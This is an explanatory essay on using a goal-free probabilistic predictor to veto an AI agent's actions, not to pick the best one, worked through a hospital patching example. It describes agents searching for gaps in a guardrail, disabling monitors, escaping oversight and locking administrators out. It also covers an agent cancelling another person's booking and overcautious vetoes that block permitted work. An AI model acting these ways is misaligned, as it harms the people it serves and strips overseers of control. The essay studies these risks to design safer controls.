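# Using a probabilistic predictor to veto harmful actions rather than to select the best one

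## Two uses of a predictor and the Scientist AI proposal

A predictor is an AI system that estimates how probable events are, including whether a given action will lead to harm. People can use it to choose actions, by carrying out whichever one has the best forecast. They can also let someone or something else choose, and use the predictor only to block actions that look too dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed the second use as a safeguard on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. His proposed predictor, called Scientist AI, is designed to have no goals.

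Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the design with a software patch. An agent proposes the patch, and the predictor estimates whether it will repair the weakness, interrupt an essential service or open a new hole. Suppose that a hospital's booking server has a security hole, that an agent has written four patches for it, and that the forecasts come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

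| Patch | Chance that it closes the hole | Chance that it takes the server down |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.2% |
| B | 85% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 0.6% |
| D | 97% | 6% |

Someone who uses the predictor to find the best repair scores every patch and installs the one with the top score, patch D. This is maximization, often written argmax. Someone who uses the predictor as a veto first decides what must not happen (the harm event, here the server going down) and how much risk of it is tolerable (the threshold, say 1%). The veto then rejects patches B and D and allows A and C. The proposer, the system that suggests the actions (here the agent), chooses between A and C. If the veto had rejected all four patches, the hospital would have fallen back on a default, such as leaving the server alone until a person had looked at it. Engineers usually call this kind of arrangement a guardrail.

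A sensible engineer selecting a patch would deduct something for outages, and with a moderate deduction patch C scores highest. But the forecasts would still determine which action is taken, whereas a veto uses them only to rule actions out.

The difference matters because maximization can make a system without goals behave like an agent. The predictor has no preference about whether the hole gets closed. But a small program could repeatedly ask it which action makes "the hole stays closed for a year" most probable, carry out that action and feed back the result. If the forecasts are good, one high-scoring action may be to remove the administrators' power to undo the patch, since that makes the patch more likely to last the year. The search would find this step without anyone having programmed it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break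 agency down into intelligence, the means to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A good predictor has intelligence, and the loop supplies the other two. They warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, even without intending to. They also warn that asking a predictor for plans that are likely to work can mimic reward maximization, and that a goal which is hard to reach within the safety rules pushes the search towards loopholes in those rules.

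### What the forecasts rest on

The 6% for patch D is useful only if it corresponds to a real frequency. If the predictor is calibrated, about 6 in 100 of the patches it gives a 6% chance of causing an outage will cause one. But calibration is always relative to some stream of cases, so a predictor could be calibrated on the patches that ordinary programmers write and far off on patches that an agent has reworked until they passed. Bengio and colleagues add that calibration does not make a system honest. A language model may have well-calibrated guesses about what people will write next, but those guesses reflect how often people assert something rather than whether it is true.

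In Bengio's design, each percentage is a weighted average of the predictions of different theories. A theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces what we observe and when harm follows. Suppose there are two theories about patch D. In the first, the patch affects nothing else, and the chance of an outage is 0.1%. In the second, an old billing program depends on a function that the patch removes, and the chance is 30%. Each theory starts with some weight, more if its description is short, and the weight then rises or falls depending on how well the theory accounts for the data. The resulting probability of each theory is its posterior. If the posterior is 80% for the first theory and 20% for the second, the weighted average is about 6%, which is the figure in the table.

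Ordinary training does little to make a neural network account for both theories. Bengio and colleagues point out that the usual objectives score a network just as well if it assigns all its probability to a single explanation that fits the data. If the network settled on the harmless theory, its forecast for patch D would be 0.1%, and the patch would pass.

### How the proposal developed

In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, a May 2025 essay for TIME, Bengio dates his change of mind to January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. The progress private laboratories had already made towards human-level AI alarmed him more than the chatbot itself. He began to write about safer designs that year.

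The central idea comes from Bengio's February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which proposed that an AI keep track of all the theories that remain plausible given the data and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. The correct theory fits the data, so it is among the plausible ones, and if no plausible theory predicts harm, the correct one doesn't either. Under this rule, the AI could reject patch D because of the billing theory alone, whatever the average. Bengio noted that the rule's weak point is that the AI may miss a plausible theory. He was much less worried about wrongly included theories, since they only make the AI more careful than it needs to be.

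In the February post, the same network would suggest actions and reject the unsafe ones, so a theory missing from the check would also be missing from the planning. By August 2024, Bengio had assigned these roles to separate systems. His *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* introduced a technical paper with six co-authors, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, in which the oracle is the predictor and the agent is the system it checks. The paper based the rejection rule on an upper bound on the probability of harm, which the guardrail would calculate for each action, in its context, while the agent is running. Bengio contrasted this with the tests that developers run on AI systems, which are spot checks and which a system might recognise as tests and behave well for. The paper's experiments simulated toy problems small enough for exact calculation.

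The paper of February 2025 turned the idea into a research programme. Bengio and colleagues did without equations and described a whole system, in which a world model generates theories and an "inference machine" answers questions by weighing them. They foresaw three uses:

1. a tool that helps human scientists form hypotheses and design experiments;
2. a guardrail that checks the actions an AI agent proposes and blocks the risky ones;
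3. a research aid for finding out whether anyone can build superintelligent AI safely, and how.

Under the Scientist AI proposal, developers could soon build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. In the longer run, they would train a system from scratch, because existing models learn by imitating people and may pick up human drives. The proposal also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Vetoing the actions of the strongest agents therefore requires an equally strong predictor, which nobody can build cheaply.

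In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal as a nonprofit with more than 15 researchers, after it was incubated at Mila, the AI institute he had founded there. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported initial backing of $30 million, including money from one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing deception and self-preservation, and that its nonprofit status was meant to insulate it from market and government pressures. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which made governments its largest known backers.

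*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals, which the 2025 paper had argued only in words. The design relies on two features. First, the training data present each claim as something that somebody claimed. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company states that its product is safe. The data record that the company said this on a certain date, and the predictor has to judge from all the evidence whether it is true. Second, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. A forecast of a bank run might cause one, but the predictor would get no reward for causing it.

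These features and some substantial assumptions are the basis for a proof that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account of the argument, explains that the proof does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, from November 2026, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to block other systems' actions when the estimated risk crosses a threshold.

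### The case for vetoing only, and the doubts about it

A veto could let people get work out of a powerful agent without having to trust it. The agent may have bad goals, and nobody needs to settle whether it does, as long as every consequential action first passes a predictor that has no goals and gives an honest estimate of the risk. People then need to trust only the predictor, whose whole task is forecasting. And since nobody carries out an action because it has the top forecast, the predictor should never drive the kind of loop that locked the hospital's administrators out. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that companies not build general agents of human ability at all, and propose the guardrail as a pragmatic fallback in case they do.

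The proposal does not always use the predictor only to veto. In the 2026 design, the code around the predictor may "veto or rank" candidate outputs on safety grounds. Lu and Bengio have the predictor estimate benefits as well as harms, and they allow outcomes between yes and no, such as a further check or a request for human approval. Human approval changes the argument little, but ranking changes it more because it reintroduces some selection. An argument that holds for a system that only vetoes may not hold for one that also picks the safest-looking candidate.

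Bengio's August 2024 post ends with a list of open problems that includes the main doubts about the veto. One is that the proposer may search for gaps in the guardrail. An agent that has had patch D refused can rewrite it and submit it again, or split it into four smaller changes that each look harmless. Every predictor makes errors, and a proposer that tries enough variants will tend to find some whose harm the predictor underestimates. This is closely related to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate is usually ahead partly by luck. It can happen without hostile intent if training rewarded the agent for getting patches installed. One reply is the requirement that the guardrail be as capable as the agent, but Bengio and colleagues concede that they do not know whether a guardrail would hold against an agent that hides its goals, and the 2026 argument does not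 cover adversarial queries.

Another doubt is that a cautious veto may block nearly everything. If plausible theories are plentiful, the February 2024 rule is safe but unhelpful, because for almost any change to a hospital server, someone can come up with a theory that fits the data and in which the server goes down. Blocking can also do harm, since a veto that stops all four patches leaves the security hole open. Bengio asks for "moderate overcautiousness", meaning an estimate at least as high as the true risk but not massively higher, and lists this as a problem to solve.

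The predictor itself could also be wrong by accident. Its data may not cover the case, or its search may not have found the right theory, and it then wrongly estimates the probability of harm at 0.1%. A worse possibility is a network that forecasts well almost everywhere but gives low estimates of harm for the few actions that together add up to a disaster. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this. The formal argument of 2026 is about this second kind of failure. Bengio and colleagues explicitly set aside uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, although either kind of failure could take down a hospital's server.

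Addressing one of these doubts can also make another worse. If the hospital worries that its agent is looking for gaps, or that the forecasts are slightly too low, the obvious response is to cut the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, but then none of the four patches passes.

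## How a veto decision is made

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes patch D, the one with a 6% chance of taking the booking server down. The agent cannot install the patch itself, because a layer of ordinary software, called a harness, controls its tools and permissions. The harness holds the proposal, queries the predictor about it and compares the answer with the threshold. It then either installs the patch or uses a fallback. In Lu and Bengio's version, people must decide in advance the agent's goal, what it may access or change, which harms are unacceptable, where the thresholds lie and which decisions need human approval.

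### From proposal to fallback

The question has to name the action, describe the situation and state the harm event. It also needs a time limit, since almost any server goes down eventually. For patch D, the question might be "If the hospital installs patch D at 2 a.m. tonight, will the booking server go down within 24 hours?"

A veto depends on the probability of harm if an action is taken, and a predictor can misjudge that probability by treating the action as evidence. For example, hospitals tend to rush in software patches when they are already under attack, so learning that a hospital has installed a patch is weak evidence of an attack, and attacks cause outages. A predictor that treated the installation as evidence would count some of that risk against the patch. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues avoid this by treating whatever the system releases as an intervention. The predictor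 calculates probabilities as if someone had made the event happen, which may change its forecasts of the future but not the probabilities it assigns to past events.

The guardrail should refuse to answer some questions at all. An agent could ask about patch D on the assumption that nobody has ever used the booking server. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail reject a question as unsafe if its premise is impossible. The reason lies in the definition of conditional probability. For a premise X,

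P(H given X) = P(H and X) / P(X).

If X is impossible, P(H and X) and P(X) are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. Any answer then satisfies the predictor's training equally well, so a hidden aim could determine which one it gives. An extremely unlikely premise also makes the answer unreliable. Suppose P(X) is 2 in a billion and P(H and X) is 1 in a billion, which makes the answer 50%. An error of 1 in a billion in P(H and X) would change it to 0% or 100%. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail also reject premises below some small probability, especially if harm could result, or refer the question to a person. They don't specify the threshold. A drawback of this rule is that the predictor may assign a near-zero probability to a real emergency if its data doesn't yet include the event.

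Patch D involves no strange premise. The predictor estimates a 6% probability of harm, averaged over its theories. This is above the 1% threshold, so the harness does not install the patch.

The harness determines what happens after a refusal. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran this kind of loop with current agents on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When their gate blocks an action, the agent receives feedback and proposes another. If the agent changes the tool, its settings or the operation, the proposal counts as a new action and needs a new forecast. If the agent reaches its limit on checks and revisions, or the predictor fails to return a forecast, the run ends as the operator has configured. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-using agents, can block an action as unsafe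 or as unrelated to the user's instruction. In both cases the agent gets a short explanation and tries again from the same screen.

Such feedback might show the hospital's agent that an old billing program needs a function that patch D removes. The agent could restore the function and resubmit the patch, which might then pass at 0.8%. The feedback is meant to work this way, but it would also help an agent that aimed only to get under 1%.

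Sometimes every available action is vetoed. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent that repeatedly chose among ten slot-machine arms, some of which could explode. The guardrail removed the arms whose estimated risk was too high, and if it removed all ten, the episode ended. The agent lost only the reward it might still have earned. A hospital with a security hole in its server can't end the episode this way, because the server is still running.

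For real systems, the 2025 paper suggests, among other options, handing over to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds, pointing to the safest option, or deferring to people. Lu and Bengio's harness can also let an action go ahead under additional controls, which for a patch might mean trying it on a copy of the server first. Somebody has to check that the hospital's chosen fallback is safe at that moment. For example, if the veto blocks the next step after the agent has taken the server offline to install a patch, doing nothing leaves the server down, which is the harm event.

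### The harm event and its readings

The harm event H is binary, so a ten-minute outage counts as much as a ten-day one. A hospital that cares about the difference needs to define two harm events, each with its own threshold.

Bengio and colleagues consider larger harms than a failed booking server. In one of their examples, the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server or persuading operators to switch off monitoring. In another, economic, computational or political resources have become concentrated in one actor beyond a specified limit. A third example, for a mental-health chatbot, is severe harm to some number of users who were healthy at the start. People still have to define "meaningfully", set the limit and choose the number of users.

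A veto covers only the harms that people have named. Lu and Bengio recount a case from Australia, reported by ABC News, in which a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A veto whose harm event was "the booking system goes down" would have allowed that action even with an accurate forecast. To block it, someone would have had to think of a harm event such as "the agent cancels a reservation without its owner's consent" beforehand.

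Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing the right H is a hard question of values, and they leave it open. They add that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because H is used only in the guardrail and the analysis of the system, and nobody trains the predictor to avoid H. This is a good reply for the predictor but a weaker one for the proposer, because an agent that optimizes for approval of its actions has a strong incentive to look for harms that the wording of H leaves out.

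In his February 2024 post, Bengio preferred to define harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or in a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to have the AI consider every plausible interpretation in light of human culture as a whole. He argued against training the predictor on thousands of labelled examples of harm, because a network could too easily fit the examples without learning the concept.

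Even "the booking server goes down" has more than one reading. It may mean that the server stops responding, or that patients can't book, which could happen while the server still responds. Suppose patch C has a 0.6% chance of causing the first and a 4% chance of causing the second. The second chance is higher because the patch breaks the log-in page on older phones, and it includes the first because patients can never book when the server isn't responding. If the predictor assigns a probability of 95% to the first reading and 5% to the second, the weighted average is 0.77% and the patch passes. If it assigns 80% and 20%, the average is 1.28% and the veto blocks the patch.

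In the stricter check described in the 2025 paper, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rule. That probability is 4% here, so patch C fails as long as the second reading counts as plausible. The 2026 design relies on the average, and requires that the predictor not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data prove it wrong. A dangerous reading then raises the estimate without any special rule, but as the 95% case shows, it may not raise it enough. Assigning probabilities to a sentence's possible meanings is still one of the open problems listed in the 2024 paper.

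More data will settle some ambiguities, but not whether H refers to a harm or to the record of that harm. Suppose the hospital learns of outages from a monitoring program. The predictor could interpret H as "the server is down" or as "the monitor records the server as down", and as long as the monitor works, every record fits both readings equally well. The readings differ only for an action that disables the monitor, which is harmless on the second reading because no outage is ever recorded again. Bengio and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024. A guardrail that still treats both readings as possible can block the first act of tampering, provided that tampering is a harm in itself under the correct reading.

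### An absolute and a relative threshold

The hospital's 1% limit is an absolute threshold, the kind that the 2024 paper used. The guardrail blocks an action if

P(H given the action and the situation) > C.

In the 2026 paper the guardrail makes a comparison instead. The predictor gives two forecasts of H for the same situation, one supposing that the system acts and one supposing that it abstains. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail blocks the action if

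log-odds(H if the system acts) − log-odds(H if it abstains) ≥ L.

A fall in the log-odds counts as zero. Bengio and colleagues wrote this definition for a predictor that publishes forecasts, where the "action" is to release an answer and abstaining means giving none, but the comparison works in the same way for an agent's actions once it is clear what abstaining amounts to. With L = 0.5, an action passes if it multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 1.65. Here is how the two rules treat three cases:

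| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it acts | Rise in log-odds | Relative rule (L = 0.5) | Absolute rule (C = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | blocks | allows |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11 | allows | blocks |
| 10% | 5% | 0 (the risk falls) | allows | blocks |

The absolute and relative rules disagree in every row. The third row is the most awkward for the absolute rule because it blocks a patch that halves the risk. If attackers are already inside the hospital's network and the server has a 10% chance of going down tonight, the patch lowers that chance to 5%, which is still too high for the absolute rule. Defining H as an outage that the patch itself causes would avoid this, but the predictor would then have to determine who or what caused each outage. The relative rule doesn't require this because it counts only the harm that acting adds. Bengio and colleagues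 point out that it also needs no assumption about how high the background risk is, and that a system that cannot influence H passes automatically.

The first two rows are a bigger problem for the relative rule, which blocks an action that would cause 9 additional harms in a million cases and allows one that would cause 10,000. At low probabilities, the rise in log-odds depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a tenfold increase in a tiny risk counts as large, while an increase from 10% to 11% counts as small.

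This is desirable for some harms. An AI system's escape from human oversight should have a very low background probability, and an action that makes it ten times likelier should be vetoed even if the resulting risk is only 1 in 100,000. Where the background risk is already high, the rule becomes permissive. With L = 0.5, an action can raise a risk from 10% to about 15%, or from 50% to about 62%. If an attack has given the hospital's server a 50% chance of going down, the agent may take an action that causes up to about 12 more outages per 100 such nights. The next action may then be judged against this higher background risk, so a series of permitted increases can add up. A hospital could add a second limit, such as vetoing any action that raises the risk by more than half a percentage point. This would block the step from 10% to 11% but still allow the patch that halves the risk.

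Under the 2026 definition, setting L to zero would block every action, including those that make people safer, because a fall in risk counts as zero and the guardrail blocks at L as well as above it. Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, so Bengio and colleagues clip each probability to a range that stops slightly short of both ends, but they don't specify how far short. The relative rule therefore misses any increase in risk that stays below the lowest permitted value. If that value were 1 in 100,000, both forecasts in the table's first row would become 1 in 100,000, the calculated rise would be zero and the action would pass.

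### When abstaining does harm

Bengio and colleagues caution that the relative rule assumes withholding is the conservative option and abstaining leads to inaction. Where abstaining is itself risky, the threshold "requires separate analysis", and a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a conservative default action or policy.

The assumption fails in many hospital settings. For example, an agent running a ward's infusion pumps might propose a dose of adrenaline for a patient with a severe allergic reaction. Suppose the predictor estimates a 20% chance that the patient dies without the dose and a 5% chance with it (these numbers are also invented). An absolute threshold of 1% would block the dose, but the relative rule would allow it because the dose lowers the risk.

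But the relative rule correctly permits the adrenaline only because H is the patient's death from any cause. Developers might well prefer the harm event "a patient dies from a drug that the agent gave", since they expect to be held responsible for that. The probability of this event might be, say, 1 in a million without the dose and 1 in 1,000 with it. The log-odds rise by about 6.9, so the guardrail blocks the adrenaline. The patient then has a 20% chance of dying, which neither forecast includes.

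The meaning of "abstain" matters just as much. If the pump calls a nurse whenever the guardrail refuses a dose, and the nurse arrives within two minutes, the chance of death without the agent's dose may be only 3%. A dose with a 5% risk of death would then raise the log-odds by 0.53, and the guardrail correctly blocks it because calling the nurse is the better option. On a night when no nurse is free, the patient could die under the same default unless the predictor accounts for staffing. Human review is the most common fallback in these proposals, but its value depends on how quickly a human arrives. The guardrail also cannot approve adrenaline if the agent never proposes it.

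Refusing to provide information can do harm in the same way. A guardrail might stop an AI model from explaining the hole in the hospital's server because the explanation would help an attacker, but then the administrators wouldn't learn how to close it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that refusals can withhold warnings and remedies that people need, including ones that would reveal a fault in the safety policy itself. They also prove that if a language model can produce any text, and no algorithm can decide which texts break the policy, then a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof gives no error rate, and their argument that refusals can be dangerous is a separate, ethical one. They recommend assessing the harm from what a guardrail blocks alongside the harm from what it allows.

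Safety tests often leave out the first of these. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictor's forecasts before they reached the gate. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, while its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The safety score counts breaches of the limits on tools, resources and the flow of information, so an agent that does very little can score well, regardless of how this affects the people who needed the work.

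## Whether a veto avoids the pressure of maximization

Suppose the hospital's agent writes ten patches that would all work equally well, and the predictor's forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. If the hospital installs the patch with the highest forecast, it will probably work less well than predicted. That patch ranked first only because its forecast had the largest upward error.

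### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each estimate taken alone is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85σ on average. The gap grows with the number of options:

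| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the top-scored one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

If every patch has a 75% chance of closing the hole and σ is 5 percentage points, the best of ten forecasts will be about 83%, and the best of a thousand about 91%. The average overestimate keeps growing with the number of options, N, but more and more slowly. It stays below σ√(2 ln N) and gets close to it when N is very large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this standard result to choosing among the outputs of a language model.

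The curse doesn't require equal options or normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let T be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. T's estimate is at least as high as B's, and T's true value is at most as high as B's. Therefore

estimate(T) − value(T) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B).

The right-hand side averages zero because the choice of B does not depend on the estimates and B's estimate is unbiased. The overestimate of T therefore averages zero or more.

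Options of equal true value are the worst case, because even perfect estimates would rank them equally. If three options lie one σ apart in true value, the average overestimate falls to 0.54σ, and the best option gets the top score 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22σ, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.) Errors that all the options share also do less damage. If the predictor misjudges how attackers would use the hole, all ten forecasts may shift together, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

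Smith and Winkler also offer a remedy, which is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. If the true values of the patches vary about as much as the errors do, this means moving every estimate halfway back towards the average. Estimates corrected in this way are no longer subject to the curse.

The correction makes forecasts calibrated rather than unbiased. Forecasts are unbiased if patches with a true 75% chance of working get a 75% forecast on average, and calibrated if 75% of the patches with a 75% forecast work. Picking the highest forecast introduces bias, but the forecasts stay calibrated if each one is the correct posterior probability given all the data. People could therefore maximize the forecasts of an ideal Scientist AI without systematic disappointment, although the search might still find the step that locks the administrators out.

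But as Ben-Haim asks, where would the probability distributions for the correction come from? A real predictor has to learn them, and it will get some of them wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of what maximization does with such a mistake. A model produces three possible outputs, and a flawed score partly rewards an irrelevant feature:

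| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Flawed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Someone who always picks the output with the top score gets output 3, the worst of the three, every time. The score still looks useful because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and output 3 rarely appears.

Selection doesn't always do this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true quality of a model's output can change as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or keep declining. Moderate selection can therefore be useful, but it is hard to know when to stop.

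### What changes with a veto

Suppose a veto blocks any output that scores below 0.6 and allows the rest. Outputs 1 and 3 pass, but the model produces output 1 far more often, so output 1 makes up about 96% of what gets through. Average acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.74 without the veto and 0.4 from picking the top-scoring output. The veto relies on the same flawed score as picking the top-scoring output does, but the flaw only lets output 3 through and doesn't make it more common relative to output 1.

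A veto still selects on forecasts, so it doesn't escape the curse completely. Suppose many patches carry the same true risk and the predictor gives each a risk score with a normal error of size σ. If the veto blocks the 5% with the highest scores, the scores of the remaining patches are too low by 0.11σ on average. This figure is the same whether the programmers write a thousand patches or a million, whereas the lowest score among a million is too low by 4.9σ. The veto's average error depends on the share of patches it accepts. The error rises to about 1.8σ if the veto accepts only the lowest-scoring 10%, and to 2.7σ at 1%, so a veto that rejects almost everything has much of the same problem as picking the patch with the lowest score.

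All of this assumes that proposals come from a fixed source that the veto does not influence. For example, the hospital's programmers might write patches as they always have and submit each one once. An agent that learns from refusals, or keeps resubmitting until something passes, changes which proposals arrive, so that case needs a separate analysis.

For a fixed source, there are two simple limits on how often an accepted action does harm. One applies if the predictor is calibrated on the proposals from that source. The fraction of accepted patches that cause an outage then equals their average forecast. Since the veto accepts nothing above C,

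P(H given acceptance) = average forecast among accepted actions ≤ C.

With a threshold of 1%, at most 1% of the installed patches bring the server down in the long run, however many patches the programmers write. This holds as long as the forecasts for the accepted patches are right on average, even if some of them are wrong. A few terrible forecasts do little damage if the source rarely proposes the actions they concern.

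This tolerance matters because Bengio and colleagues promise only this kind of accuracy for their 2026 design. Their claim covers the distribution of questions the predictor will be asked in use, and they accept that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. A veto on ordinary proposals seldom involves those questions, but a search for the most extreme forecast is likely to end at one.

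The other limit holds even if the forecasts are worthless. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(H given acceptance) = P(H and acceptance) / P(acceptance) ≤ P(H) / P(acceptance).

If 1% of proposals are harmful and the veto accepts at least half of all proposals, at most 2% of the accepted ones can be harmful. This holds even if someone wrote the predictor to harm the hospital. The limit is useless for a veto that accepts only 1% of proposals, since everything it accepts could be harmful.

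Anyone who knows the false-pass rate, the fraction of harmful actions that the veto lets through, can replace the inequality with an exact figure:

P(H given acceptance) = P(H) × false-pass rate / P(acceptance).

*Mining or Synthesis* (2026) uses the same formula for wrong answers that slip past an automatic checker of mathematical solutions.

### A million possible actions

Suppose there are a million possible actions on the hospital's systems, of which 1% are harmful. The veto misses 1 in 1,000 of the harmful actions and blocks 5% of the safe ones.

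| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 9,990 | 49,500 | 59,490 |
| Accepted | 10 | 940,500 | 940,510 |

If the source proposes actions at random, about 1 in 94,000 accepted actions is harmful, compared with 1 in 100 without the veto. A system that carries out 1,000 accepted actions a day would then cause harm about once every three months. That rate might be acceptable if the harm is a short outage of the booking server, but it would be far too high for irreversible harm.

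The figure also depends heavily on which actions the source proposes. Suppose the ten missed actions are all among 100 that involve the old billing program. In a month when the programmers work only on that program, at least 1 in 10 accepted actions is harmful, even though neither the predictor nor the threshold has changed. Errors shared across a class of actions do little to distort a ranking, but they can be the more dangerous kind for a veto because they let a whole class of harmful actions through together.

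### Four rules for using the same forecasts

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that lies between maximizing and filtering. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her 2016 paper on the rule before it was presented. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%.

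Taylor proved that the expected cost of a quantilizer that uses the top 10% is at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from the trusted distribution, because restricting the choice to the top 10% makes any given action at most 10 times as likely. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. If expected cost is the probability of harm, the bound for the top 10% is the same limit as before, P(H) / P(acceptance), with 10% of actions accepted. A quantilizer fixes the accepted fraction in advance, but under a veto that fraction depends on the proposals, because the veto fixes only the highest tolerable forecast.

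The protection comes from the trusted distribution. *when to use quantilization* illustrates this with a teacher who lists what an AI should avoid. The teacher may forget some possible failures, but probably not the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures missing from the list should therefore be rare in the teacher's own behaviour, and multiplying a very small probability by 10 may be tolerable.

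The factor of 10 is less tolerable over many steps because it compounds. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and this may be one reason. If a quantilizer using the top 10% makes five choices in a row, a particular sequence of five actions can become 100,000 times as likely as it would be for a person. For a veto that accepts 94% of proposals at every step, the corresponding factor is about 1.4.

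Another way to use the predictor is to ask which of the available actions has the lowest predicted harm. This sounds like an especially careful veto, but it is maximization again, with "no harm" as the goal. The table gives the highest possible chance of harm for each rule if nobody can vouch for the forecasts:

| Rule | Action carried out | Limit on P(H) | If 1% of proposals are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
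| Maximize a forecast | The best-scoring of N proposals | N × P(H) | No protection once N reaches 100 |
| Quantilize | A random one from the top fraction q | P(H) / q | 10% for the top tenth |
| Filter by threshold | Any proposal with a forecast of at most C | P(H) / P(acceptance) | 1.06% if 94% pass |
| Choose the lowest predicted harm | The lowest-risk of N proposals | N × P(H) | No protection once N reaches 100 |

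These are worst cases, and every rule does better with good forecasts. Whether the lowest-harm rule beats the threshold depends on how the predictor errs. Suppose it gave the ten harmful actions it missed, out of the million, a risk of 0.9%, just under the threshold. The lowest-harm rule would then avoid all ten. But suppose it failed to detect what makes them dangerous and gave them a risk of zero, while every safe action got at least 0.01%. The lowest-harm rule, searching all million actions, would then pick a harmful one every time. With the threshold, the rate of harmful choices is 1 in 94,000 in both cases.

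*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this kind of contest for language models that generate many answers and keep the one with the top score. The outcome depends on how the most extreme scores of the wrong answers compare with those of the right ones. If scores are normally distributed and those of the wrong answers vary widely, more samples can make the result worse. The average accuracy of the forecasts is not enough to determine the outcome, and very few cases are available for checking the extremes.

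*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that picking the best of n samples never produces anything the source couldn't have produced. Whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how likely the source is to propose that exploit and on the number of draws. In the hospital's case, the ten missed actions make up 1 in 100,000 of the possible actions, so the chance that at least one turns up is 0.1% in 100 random draws and 63% in 100,000.

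The lowest-harm rule isn't safe even with accurate forecasts, because it would favour actions that make an outage less likely, including taking away the administrators' power to shut the server down. A threshold would also allow that action, unless another harm event covered it, but it wouldn't favour it over an ordinary patch.

Some versions of the Scientist AI proposal move in this direction. In a fallback that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, the guardrail points to the safest option. The 2026 paper allows a preference for lower predicted harm in a narrower case, where more than one forecast could be correct if published. For example, a forecast of a bank run can help cause one, so forecasts of 5% and 90% might each be correct. The code around the predictor may then release the forecast with the lower predicted harm, as long as people have stated the criterion openly and audited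 it.

With two or three candidates, this is mild selection, since the chance of harm is at most two or three times that of a single proposal. It becomes full maximization when the predictor compares thousands of options, or when a program generates new ones until the forecast stops falling. To keep a pure veto, a hospital could have the guardrail return only yes or no and let the programmers choose among the permitted patches without seeing the forecasts.

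### The case against optimizing a grader

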